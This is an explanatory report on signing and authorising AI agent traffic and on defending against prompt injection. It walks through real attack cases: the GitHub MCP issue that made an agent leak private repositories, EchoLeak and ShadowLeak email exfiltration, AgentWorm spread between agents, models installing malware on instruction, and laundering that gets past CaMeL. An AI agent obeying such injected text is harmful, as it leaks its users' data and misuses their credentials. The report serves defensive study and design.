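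### A signature on each web request

Many agents visit the hotel's website. Sites have long recognised bots by their IP addresses and by the User-Agent line, which any program can fill with any name. Meunier and Major (2026) propose in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that bots sign their requests instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and an IETF working group adopted their draft in September 2026. The draft builds on RFC 9421, a standard for signing chosen parts of HTTP messages.

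A signed request from Maya's agent would look like this, with the long values described:

```
GET /rooms HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://trips.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
  created=(time); expires=(time); keyid=(key); tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=(signature)
```

The hotel's website fetches the public keys that trips.example publishes at a standard address, picks the one named in "keyid", and checks the signature. The signature covers the name of the receiving site ("@authority", here hotel.example), the address of the sender's keys, and the times of signing and expiry.

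The signature doesn't have to cover the page, the type of request or the body. A signature on the site's name alone is valid for any request to that site until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Someone who finds the signature in a proxy's log could take it from a request to view rooms and attach it to a request to cancel a booking. Meunier and Major left the body optional because most bots only fetch pages, and requiring a hash of the body would make agents store each body before sending it. An agent that makes bookings can and should sign the body too.

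A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether they are honest, or whether Maya approved the request. An operator with a bad record can also abandon the address and start again at a new one, just as a spammer can with a domain.

For traffic between companies' own services, IETF's *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload HTTP-Sig* (2026) combines RFC 9421 with an identity token. The caller signs with a private key tied to the token, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

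Servers can also use RFC 9421 to sign their replies. Meunier and Major recommend signing the lists of keys this way, with a signature that covers the site's name and a hash of the contents. A hotel could sign its room offers the same way, but Meunier and Major don't ask websites to sign ordinary pages.

### What DMARC has and agents lack

Agents now have close counterparts to DKIM, but only parts of what DMARC added.

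| Email | Nearest counterpart for agents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| SPF's list of permitted servers | Published lists of a bot's IP addresses | A reliable link between a rented address and the bot's operator |
| DKIM's signature | HTTP Message Signatures | A required signature on the body |
| DMARC's identifier alignment | Checking that a key comes from the named domain | A required comparison with the owner named on an A2A card |
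| DMARC's policy for failures | None in the bot or A2A standards | A way for owners to state that all their agents sign |
| DMARC's reports | None in the bot or A2A standards | A way for owners to learn who is using their name |

Suppose trips.example signs everything its agents send, and a company that copies hotel prices puts "trips.example" in its User-Agent line without signing. The bot draft states that a website can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature and has no grounds to treat the request differently. That is sensible for the web as a whole, since people's browsers don't sign requests either. But trips.example has no standard way to ask hotels to refuse unsigned requests in its name, as a domain owner can do for email by publishing a "reject" policy.

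The owner of an impersonated domain may not find out about the abuse. Meunier and Major describe a mistake in which a website stores keys by their identifiers without recording who published them. A forger signs a request with their own key, which the site has already seen, but names trips.example as the sender. The site finds the key among its stored keys and attributes the request to trips.example. Since the site never contacts trips.example, the domain's owner can't detect the error or stop it. A daily report like those DMARC provides would show the owner traffic signed with a key they had never published.

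Reports would also help an owner find legitimate agents that someone forgot to register. Without these reports, an owner that asked hotels to refuse unsigned requests could cut off some of its own customers, just as the bank in the DMARC example could have lost its branch's appointment reminders.

### Proposals to copy DMARC through DNS

*Leveraging DMARC in the Context of the Modern AI and MCP-Enabled Enterprise* (Amoroso and Garcia-Tobar, 2026) proposes a "DMARC for agents". Agents would sign their messages with signatures tied to a domain, and receivers could reject or isolate any message that fails the check. Amoroso and Garcia-Tobar argue that companies already control their domains and that DMARC turned separate checks into a single system with a policy and reports. They admit that this wouldn't be enough, because agents also need limited permissions and monitoring while they work,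 and that far fewer large companies fully enforce DMARC than publish a record.

DigiCert, which sells digital certificates and DNS services, has built a version. *The Domain Is the Root of Trust* (Dickson, Rodriguez and Trinidad, 2026), written for the market research firm IDC, describes it. The owner of trips.example would publish a record at _agentpolicy.trips.example that lists the domain's agents, the authority that issued their credentials, and what they may do, such as read data or use certain services.

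When an agent arrives at another company's MCP gateway and claims to come from trips.example, the gateway looks up this record. It checks that DigiCert's certificate authority signed the agent's credential, that the record permits the requested access, and that the agent's "passport", a signed token, is valid and hasn't expired. If any check fails, the gateway ends the session and logs the event. DNS also blocks lookups of unapproved domains while the agent works, so a hijacked agent can't connect to attacker.example.

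Unlike the other systems, this one includes a policy for failures, and it needs no new software on users' computers. Dickson and colleagues also identify weaknesses. A company with dozens of agents may have hundreds within 18 months, and an outdated record can leave gaps that nobody notices until something goes wrong. A record that permits too much defeats the control. An operator may also avoid the system by having its agent pose as a person.

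The design has other limits. Blocking unknown domains doesn't stop a hijacked agent from sending data through an approved one, such as the company's own email service. A standing record can allow trips.example's agents to make bookings, but it can't show that Maya agreed to one room for 280 euros. Dickson and colleagues mention a log at the gateway but no reports to the domain owner, although such reports made strict DMARC policies practical. The checks also protect the company that admits the agent more than they protect an agent reading a reply.

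DigiCert would profit if companies adopted the design, because its gateway requires a credential from DigiCert. DKIM let any domain owner publish a key without buying a certificate. Garcia-Tobar advises DigiCert and founded Valimail, which sells DMARC services. DigiCert's website hosts both papers. These interests don't make the technical argument wrong, but neither paper reports a trial in which the system stopped attacks. An open standard could keep the DNS record and accept credentials from any issuer the domain owner names.

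### One booking between two agents

Maya's booking shows what these checks leave open. Her agent and the hotel's agent use A2A:

1. The travel agent fetches the hotel's card and checks its signature. This proves to the travel agent that the hotel published the card.
2. It gets a token and attaches it to its requests. This proves to the hotel that the caller has permission to make bookings.
3. It asks for a double room from 14 to 16 May for at most 300 euros. The hotel's agent opens a task with the number b-5512.
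4. The hotel's agent offers a room for 280 euros and pauses the task until someone authorises the payment.
5. The travel agent asks Maya, who agrees.
6. The travel agent tells the hotel to charge the card on file.

Neither side has signed the text of the request, the offer or the confirmation. HTTPS protects all three while the agents communicate directly. If a booking platform passes the messages along, it can change the price in either direction, and neither agent can prove what it sent.

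Email's failures suggest what a signed confirmation should contain. The following format is invented, since no current standard requires all of these fields together:

```
from:    trips.example
to:      hotel.example
created: 10:15     expires: 10:25
id:      c81f
task:    b-5512
scope:   one room, 14-16 May, at most 280 euros, for Maya
text:    (hash of the message)
```

DKIM already covers the text, and DMARC added the link to a named sender. Replay showed why the recipient and the time belong in the signature. The last two fields come from business email compromise, where the sender can be genuine and the payment still unauthorised. Each field prevents a different attack:

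| Field left out | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Text | The booking platform changes the dates and keeps the valid signature |
| Sender | A forger signs as forger.example and presents the message as coming from trips.example |
| Recipient | A dishonest hotel forwards the confirmation to a second hotel, which also charges Maya |
| Time | Someone resends the confirmation in June, and the hotel charges her again |
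| Task | The hotel attaches the confirmation to a more expensive booking that Maya is still considering |
| Scope | A hijacked travel agent orders a suite for 900 euros, and the hotel can't tell that Maya set a limit |

The fields help only if the receiver checks them. The hotel has to check that "to" contains its own name and that b-5512 is the booking it is about to charge. An expiry time doesn't stop someone from sending the message twice within ten minutes, so the hotel also has to remember each "id" until the message expires.

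Each reply from the hotel needs the same fields in the other direction, plus a hash of the request it answers. Otherwise the platform could take a signed "Yes, you can cancel free of charge" that answered an earlier question about the same booking and present it as the answer to a new one.

If the travel agent alone writes and signs the scope field, an attacker who hijacks the agent can make it write "at most 900 euros". The limit has to come from Maya, or from a service that recorded her decision, and the agent must not be able to change it.

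### From the user to the agent to the sub-agent

The hotel then has to check a chain of permissions, which gets longer if the travel agent leaves the payment to a second agent. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists identity as an open problem because OAuth and similar systems assume a single authenticated party, either a person or a fixed piece of software, but this case involves three.

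AGNTCY has published a sample token that could represent such a chain. Adapted to Maya's booking and simplified, it would contain:

```
sub:  maya@trips.example
act:  payment-agent
      act: travel-agent
task: b-5512
may:  pay hotel.example at most 280 euros
exp:  10:25
cnf:  (fingerprint of the payment agent's key)
```

"sub" identifies the person whose authority the agents use. The outer "act" identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that delegated to it. "cnf" ties the token to the payment agent's key, so another agent that copies the token can't use it. A service that Maya and the hotel both trust would sign the whole token. AGNTCY doesn't issue tokens like this yet. Its current system lets administrators choose which tools an agent may use and which calls need a person's approval. Those rules apply to all of the agent's tasks.

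Each step in the chain should pass on no more authority than it received:

what the payment agent may do ⊆ what the travel agent may do ⊆ what Maya allowed

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) lists this narrowing among seven things that existing standards fail to provide for agents. But narrowing doesn't control totals. If Maya allows 300 euros and the travel agent gives two sub-agents limits of 300 euros each, both limits obey the rule, but the sub-agents can spend 600 euros together. Someone has to divide the budget in advance or keep a running total.

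MCP can widen an agent's authority during a long task. If a server reports that a token lacks a permission, the client asks for a new token with the missing permission and all the earlier ones. An agent that starts by reading files and later needs to write one ends up with a token for both. This rule saves users from repeated requests for consent, but it gives the agent its broadest authority at the end of the task, when it may have read the most text from strangers.

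A2A 1.0 lets an agent pause and ask for permission, as the hotel's agent did. If the payment agent pauses, the travel agent can pause its own task too, and the request moves up the chain until it reaches Maya. The specification leaves others to define what her approval covers, how long it lasts and how she can withdraw it. An approval mustn't automatically cover later messages in the same task.

Even a precise approval would be hard to enforce in software, because an A2A message has no field for the action it requests. The receiving agent has to infer the action from ordinary text. AGNTCY suggests an extra field in which the caller declares the action, for example "pay". This declaration can restrict what the caller is already allowed to do, but not expand it. If receivers treated it as proof of permission, a hijacked agent could gain authority just by declaring an action. Maya's original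 request, perhaps for somewhere quiet near the station, can help her judge what she is approving, but a payment server can't check a charge against it.

When a credential passes back down the chain, every agent that relays it can read it. The travel agent, for example, could read Maya's approval before passing it to the payment agent. The A2A specification therefore recommends sending credentials directly over a secure channel where possible. Otherwise, it recommends tying the credential to the agent that asked for it and encrypting any sensitive contents.

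### Standards still in progress

Many groups are working on these gaps. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that included people from Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, proposes using existing standards for identifying software instead of inventing new protocols. An IETF working group has adopted that draft. The IETF's OAuth group added agents acting for users to its remit in June 2026, and Sweeney counted several dozen individual drafts on parts of the problem. The same document notes that no standard yet provides a portable record of which agent used whose credential, for what, and through which chain of delegation.

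In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, also asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The request drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST is planning a demonstration.

### Replacing a signature algorithm

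All of these signatures depend on mathematical problems that nobody should be able to solve quickly. Researchers sometimes find faster ways to solve such problems, and a large enough quantum computer could solve the ones behind the most widely used signatures. In August 2024 NIST published three standards designed to withstand quantum computers, two of them for signatures. Designers of agent protocols should therefore make every algorithm replaceable.

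The current formats allow for this. An A2A signature specifies its algorithm and a card can have several signatures, so the hotel can sign with both an old and a new algorithm. The bot draft takes its algorithms from a public registry that engineers can extend. The draft also identifies a bot by the address of its keys, so trips.example keeps its reputation when it changes keys. To make the change, trips.example publishes the new key beside the old one, switches to it, and later removes the old one.

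Adding a stronger signature doesn't protect anyone while receivers still accept the weaker one. The A2A specification advises clients to verify at least one signature. If attackers can forge the weaker kind, they can present an Agent Card with only that signature, and a client that follows this advice may accept it. Spammers could use the same trick during the changeover to DKIM2.

The hotel can remove its old key, but clients that don't support the new algorithm then can't verify its cards. Clients may also keep a copy of the old key, for one day in the bot draft's example, and the draft has no way to cancel a key sooner. Clients fetch the new keys over HTTPS, which relies on signatures of its own, so an attacker who can forge a website's certificate could supply false keys for any algorithm.

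Even after the old key is gone, a forger can send a card with no signature, and many clients will accept it because signing is optional. To prevent that, the hotel would have to publish a policy that its cards always have a signature of the new kind, somewhere clients check before they trust a card. A2A's rules for signing cards don't include such a policy.

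## Genuine messages that carry someone else's instructions

Even if every tool signed its replies and every agent checked the signatures, a correctly signed reply could still contain an injection, because the service that signs a text often didn't write it.

### The carrier and the author

A signature on a tool message shows which service sent the message and that nobody has changed it since. But many services, such as code hosts, mail providers and review sites, mainly pass on what other people write. An attacker can submit an injection as a product review or a bug report, and the service will sign and deliver it like any other. A message with a valid signature can therefore contain an injection. The signature even protects the injection, because removing the injection in transit would make the signature check fail.

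The fake subpoena warning that Nick Johnson received had the same structure. Google generated and signed the alert, but the attackers wrote the warning inside it by using that text as the name of their app.

The argument is weaker for services that write their own replies. When a hotel's server quotes a room price, the hotel both writes and sends the message, so a signature shows who is responsible for the text. Such services are rarer than they seem. For example, a bank writes most of an account statement, but the person who sends a payment can type the reference line.

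Checking the source does stop attacks that depend on faking it. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes one that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, in response to a click without checking whether a person had clicked, so any other browser extension could fake the click. An origin check would prevent this, but it wouldn't protect against a stranger's text inside a genuine message.

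### A stranger's issue on a genuine server

Suppose a developer keeps a public game and several private projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Anyone with an account can open an "issue" on the public project, usually to report a bug. The developer asks an agent to look at the open issues, and the agent fetches them through GitHub's official MCP server.

| Question | Answer |
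|---|---|
| Is the agent connected to GitHub? | Yes, HTTPS confirms the domain |
| Is this GitHub's own tool? | Yes |
| May the agent read the issues? | Yes, it has the developer's token |
| Did anyone change the reply on the way? | No |
| Who wrote the issue? | A stranger |

Only the last answer gives any reason for caution, and none of the authentication checks asks that question.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs planted an issue containing instructions for the agent on a public Pac-Man project, then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the project's open issues. The agent read the project owner's private projects and published details from them in a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could see them. These included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. The agent's software asks the user to confirm each tool call by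 default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow them.

The attack works "even with fully trusted tools", and GitHub can't fix it just by changing its server. In August 2025, GitHub added a scan for passwords and other secrets in agents' tool calls that involve public projects (GitHub, 2025). The scan can stop an agent from leaking a login key, but it wouldn't catch a leaked salary, because a salary doesn't look like a login key.

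### One email to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an employee's mail and files, had a similar weakness. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outside attacker could exploit it with a single email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something internal, Copilot retrieved that email along with company documents. Its answer then caused the employee's software to send confidential data to the attacker without anyone clicking a link.

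The email read like a normal business request and got past Microsoft's injection detector. The attacker didn't need to forge an address, so the email could have passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC under the attacker's own domain.

Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and the details became public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. EchoLeak is evidence that the method worked on a widely used product, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, in which an email got ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send out data from the user's Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer watching its own network could have missed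 the theft.

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' objection that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. The outsider who sent the email had no access to the company's files, but Copilot did.

### The confused deputy

In David C's terms, Copilot was a confused deputy because it used its privileges on an outsider's behalf. Hardy took the idea in *The Confused Deputy* from an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers.

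Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it recorded statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler wrote the output to that file and destroyed the billing records.

Better proof of identity would not have helped, because the operating system had already identified the program correctly, and that program had permission. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to keep them separate. He preferred a system of capabilities, objects that each identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. Users can then pass on only the permissions they have, and this user had none for the billing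 file.

In the GitHub case, the agent pursued a stranger's goal with the authority of the developer's token. An agent is harder to fix than a compiler. Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using for each file. This was possible because separate parts of the compiler's code wrote the statistics and the debugging output. A model that has mistaken a stranger's issue for part of its task may label its actions as the developer's, so the label can't serve as a check.

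The agent also cannot ignore every instruction in outside text. Wang and colleagues point out that users often give agents tasks that depend on such text, such as setting up a project by following its configuration files. They found that many defences do well in tests mainly because the tests leave out these tasks.

### Hijacked agents with valid signatures

A hijacked agent still has its own keys and tokens, so its software signs whatever the model writes. Its messages are like email sent from a colleague's hijacked account. The attacker doesn't need access to the channels between agents, because the hijacked agent passes the attack on in its normal messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that if the hijacked agent belongs to another organisation, the recipient's organisation can't see or control how the attack spreads.

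Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested this kind of spread on an isolated network of OpenClaw agents. Their attack was designed to make each agent keep the attacker's text after a restart, act on it, and pass it to other agents. It succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials across five models. The success rate was highest, at 82 per cent, when agents recommended a malicious skill to each other. The attack could spread through up to five agents in succession, but it tended to die out when the models had to reproduce the text themselves and gradually changed it.

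The experiment studied how the attack spread, rather than whether signatures could stop it. Signatures would probably have made little difference, because each infected agent was a real participant sending its own messages. OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the necessary controls switched on.

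Models may also trust other agents too much. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (July 2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to get 18 models to install malware. Fifteen did so when the instruction was in a retrieved document, and all 18 did when it came from another agent. Proof of the other agent's identity could make this worse if a model takes it as a reason to obey.

Newer results are more encouraging. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed one agent with a mission to spread an idea in a team of six coding agents. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running models including DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Harmless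 ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily, so resistance may depend on the content being recognizably harmful. It may therefore not protect against a request that looks harmless in itself, such as one to change a supplier's bank details.

### A check the model can't see

Ordinary software checks a signature before the model reads the message, and the model then receives only text. The software can add a note that the message comes from hotel.example and passed verification, but a stranger can write the same note inside a review.

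In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how far models rely on such wording. They took passages of ordinary web text, marked each one as the user's words, then as a tool's output and so on, and recorded the model's internal activity each time. Because the text stayed the same, a simple classifier trained on these recordings could learn only the effect of the marking. They then marked real user messages as tool output. In four open models, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the words were the user's. The models' internal activity largely reflected how the text sounded rather than how it was marked.

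This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues hid the same command, to upload a private file, in web pages and varied the text around it, sometimes just stating that the user had written it. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of the attempts that the classifier rated least like the user's words and 70 per cent of those it rated most like them. The models they examined internally had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may be better at distinguishing between sources.

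Models also seem more likely to follow instructions in some places than in others. In *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times more often when it appeared in a project's documentation than when the same words appeared in a different place. A code host's signature could be equally valid for both.

### How mail servers delete forged results

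Email had a similar problem with text that claims to have passed a check. A receiving server that runs SPF, DKIM and DMARC can record the results in a header line, so that the user's email program doesn't have to repeat the work. A forger can write that line too. Suppose a message to Bob, whose provider is mail.example, arrives with this already in it:

```
Authentication-Results: mail.example;
  dkim=pass header.d=bank.example
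```

If the server leaves the line in place, Bob's email program may treat a forged message as verified. Kucherawy's 2019 standard, *Authentication-Results Header Field*, therefore requires the server to delete any such line that carries the server's own name, unless the line came directly from another server it trusts. The server adds its own result only after this step. Email programs should ignore these lines until someone has confirmed that the server follows the rule.

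The rule works because the line has a fixed name and the email program looks for results nowhere else. The program ignores a sentence in the letter that says "our security team has checked this message", though Bob may believe it. A model can be influenced by such a claim anywhere in the text it reads. A developer can delete imitations of the control tokens that mark messages, as StruQ does, but nobody can list every sentence that claims authority.

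Some agents fail even to keep track of who sent a message, the part of the problem that email solved. When a conversation gets too long, a coding agent replaces it with a summary. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested the summarising components of nine popular agents. Five first joined the conversation into one text, with a written label for each speaker, and didn't neutralise fake labels in files and web pages. In 87 to 100 per cent of runs, their summaries recorded a stranger's words as the user's instruction. The other four kept the speaker's role in a separate field, and the same attack never worked on them. In live sessions, pi, one of the vulnerable agents, went on to run the attacker's command about half the time.

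The simplest repair is to neutralise the imitation labels before joining the text, which is almost the same as the rule for mail servers. Dabirsiaghi also tried comparing the finished summary with the user's real messages, which the software still had. This caught 77 per cent of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2 per cent of the legitimate content. A written warning to the summarising model stopped only 13 to 25 per cent.

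### Labels for each piece of text

A separate field for the speaker distinguishes the user from a tool, but it doesn't distinguish between the people whose text the tool returns. For that, an agent needs provenance, a record of who wrote each part of a text and who changed it. GitHub could return labels like these with the developer's issues (the format is invented):

| Part of the reply | Written by | Role in the project |
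|---|---|---|
| Issue number and date | GitHub | Service |
| Text of the issue | m-arden | None |
| First comment | The developer | Owner |
| Second comment | m-arden | None |

The service has to send the labels in fields that its users can't write to. Signatures are useful again here, because signing the text and labels together stops an intermediary from relabeling a stranger as an owner. Services would also need to agree on what the roles mean, so that an agent could apply the same rules to a code host and a hotel site.

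A large platform records which account submitted each piece of text. A small website may not keep such records, and a dishonest one can label an injection falsely. Even an honest label identifies only the account. If the developer pastes a customer's complaint into a comment, the comment is labeled as the owner's although the customer wrote the words, and the agent again has a genuine message whose author it can't identify.

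### What happens to labels in a summary

Agents rarely pass text on unchanged. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested how well a warning about a source survives, using 100 invented cases in which several web pages repeated a claim from one unreliable source. GPT-4o recognised the problem in 97 cases when asked directly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 final answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict as a label reduced that number to three.

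The form of the label also mattered. GPT-4o-mini, the model that made this mistake most often, still made it in 22 of 30 cases when given a full record of which page cited which, but in none when given a plain verdict on the source. Jiao and colleagues studied poorly sourced claims, not hidden commands, and nobody attacked the labels, so an agent under attack might do worse. Still, their results suggest that software should pass the label along with the text and not rely on the model to mention it.

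The software then has to choose a label for text that draws on several sources. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives a summary the least trusted label of any source:

label of the summary = lowest label among its sources

An attacker then can't gain authority by getting the agent to rephrase an injection. The remaining risks include a label forged where text enters the system and a hijacked tool that the system fully trusts.

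Tracking individual values through a language model "remains an open problem", according to *Kairos* (2026), so it is often impossible to tell which sources went into a sentence. The paper's system therefore assumes that everything the agent has read so far influenced what it writes to storage, and gives the stored text the combined labels of all those sources. This is safe but crude. If one text in twenty comes from a stranger and an agent reads twenty texts chosen at random, the chance that at least one is a stranger's is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. In most such tasks, the agent's notes would carry a stranger's label, even if the stranger had only reported a spelling mistake.

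*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds this excess of warnings common in systems with strict labels. Letting the model help decide how restrictions carry over bothers users less but gives a weaker guarantee, since an injection can influence the model. A developer can avoid some unnecessary warnings by using separate agents, so that the one that reads strangers' issues never handles the private projects. Labels also have no effect unless the agent's software enforces a rule outside the model, such as one that stops the agent from opening a private project after it reads a stranger's text.

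## Limiting what a message can cause

Some of email's most useful defences don't depend on recognising a bad message. Email programs refuse to open certain attachments whoever sent them, and careful companies won't change a supplier's bank details because of an email alone. Developers can put similar limits in the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. These limits can hold even when the model follows injected instructions, but they also stop the agent from doing some of the work its users want.

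### What email programs stopped messages from doing

In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread through an email attachment that looked like a love letter but was a script. When opened, it emailed copies of itself to everyone in the victim's address book. Microsoft then released an update that made Outlook block scripts and programs sent as attachments. Gmail also blocks such files, even inside a zip archive. The rule depends only on file type, so it blocks harmless programs too, but few people need to send programs by email.

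Macros, small programs that automate work in a document, were harder to block because they sit inside Word and Excel files, which businesses routinely email. Office used to show a warning with a button that switched macros on, and attackers told their victims to click it. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default and remove that button. It paused the change in July after complaints from customers and resumed it a few weeks later.

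The security firm Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of macros in email campaigns fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. Much of the fall came before Microsoft's new default, which blocks macros in Office files from the internet, had reached most users, so attackers seem to have moved in anticipation. Over the same period, campaigns using Windows shortcuts and container files, such as disc images, rose by about 175 per cent. Office recognises files from the internet by a tag that Windows adds, but files inside a disc image often lacked it. After Microsoft fixed that in late 2022, attackers turned to OneNote notebooks, and in 2023 Microsoft blocked dangerous files inside those too.

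Email programs also restrict remote images. If a program fetches an image from the sender's server, the sender learns that someone opened the message and from which IP address. Many programs therefore wait for the reader's permission to load images, and since 2013 Gmail has fetched them through Google's servers. That hides the reader's IP address, but a sender who gives each recipient a different image URL can still tell who opened the message.

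For payments, companies can limit the damage by requiring employees to confirm new bank details by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. This can stop even a false invoice sent from a hijacked account. There are few good figures on how well the rule works, because companies seldom report payments they didn't make. Attackers have responded by putting their own phone numbers in emails and by faking voices and faces. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. The fraudsters had set up that call themselves, whereas a call-back protects the company only if the employee calls a number that the attackers didn't supply.

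### A plan made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to an agent's tool calls. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL splits the agent's work between two models, as Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never reads an email or a web page. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program.

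Suppose Anna asks her agent to send the budget to the address in Ben's latest email. The privileged model might write this program, simplified here:

```
message = latest_email(sender="Ben")
address = quarantined_model("Which address does Ben give?", message)
budget  = open_file("budget.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

If Ben's email contains an instruction to forward Anna's password resets as well, the program won't forward them, because it has no line of code that does so. The instruction may influence the quarantined model, but that model can only return text.

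An injection can still change that text. It might persuade the quarantined model to return thief@forger.example as Ben's address, and the program would then send the budget there. CaMeL deals with this by attaching labels, which its developers call capabilities, to every value:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| message | Ben's email | Anna and Ben |
| address | Ben's email, through the quarantined model | Anna and Ben |
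| budget | Anna's files | Anna and the finance team |

The address keeps its untrusted label after the quarantined model extracts it, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows with a similar example. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for sending email. If the policy lets an attachment go only to people who may read it, the interpreter stops the call or asks Anna. It would also stop the call if Ben had given his real private address and nobody had listed him as a reader.

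In AgentDojo, the simulated office described earlier, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of ordinary tasks, while an undefended agent completed 84 per cent. Its developers call the security provable because it comes from how the interpreter works, not from the model's ability to resist injected instructions. The guarantee depends on the quality of the policies and the interpreter, which can miss some of the ways one value affects another.

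A newer test found a larger drop in completed tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo so that one agent hands out work to several specialised ones. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models with no policies switched on, so only the separation between planning and reading protected the agents. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent. In a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

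### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

The few attacks that still worked exploited the way agents pass on requests. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asks the coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains an instruction to email a copy to an outside address. The coordinating agent never reads the records, but its program sends the third agent a single message containing the request "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" followed by the summary.

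The third agent treats the whole sentence as a request from its user. Its privileged model reads the injected instruction and writes a program that also sends the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text loses its untrusted label when it passes from one agent to another.

Their fix gives each request two fields, one for the instruction and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains output from a tool, and the receiving agent's privileged model never receives the data field. With this change, no attack in the test succeeded. The extra separation lowered scores on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

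SMTP separates commands from content in a similar way. But the repair assumes a hierarchy of agents that all run the same interpreter. If a hotel's agent sends a request to another company's agent, the receiver can't tell whether the hotel put a stranger's words in the instruction field, even if the hotel signed the request.

### Letting the agent plan as it goes

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it and shows the model only a name for it, such as "#read_emails_0". The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the text.

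Each value has one label for who may have written it and another for who may read it. When FIDES combines two documents, it calculates the labels like this:

possible writers = writers of the first ∪ writers of the second

permitted readers = readers of the first ∩ readers of the second

The symbol ∪ means everyone on either list, and ∩ means only the people on both. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one report and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. One policy allows an action with serious effects only if untrusted text hasn't influenced it. Another lets the agent send information only to people who may read it.

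Suppose a user asks the agent to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and add any it finds to the calendar. The agent's next step depends on what the emails contain. FIDES has a quarantined model answer yes or no, and shows the planning model only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and names, and the planning model passes them to the calendar tool without seeing them. A stranger can still cause a false appointment, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction to send money.

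Email authentication can also help an agent here. Costa and colleagues note that a mail server can verify a sender's address with DMARC, so the software could label the address as trusted and the body as untrusted. In their tests they were stricter and distrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack used.

The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed in AgentDojo with GPT-4o, when nobody was attacking:

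| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

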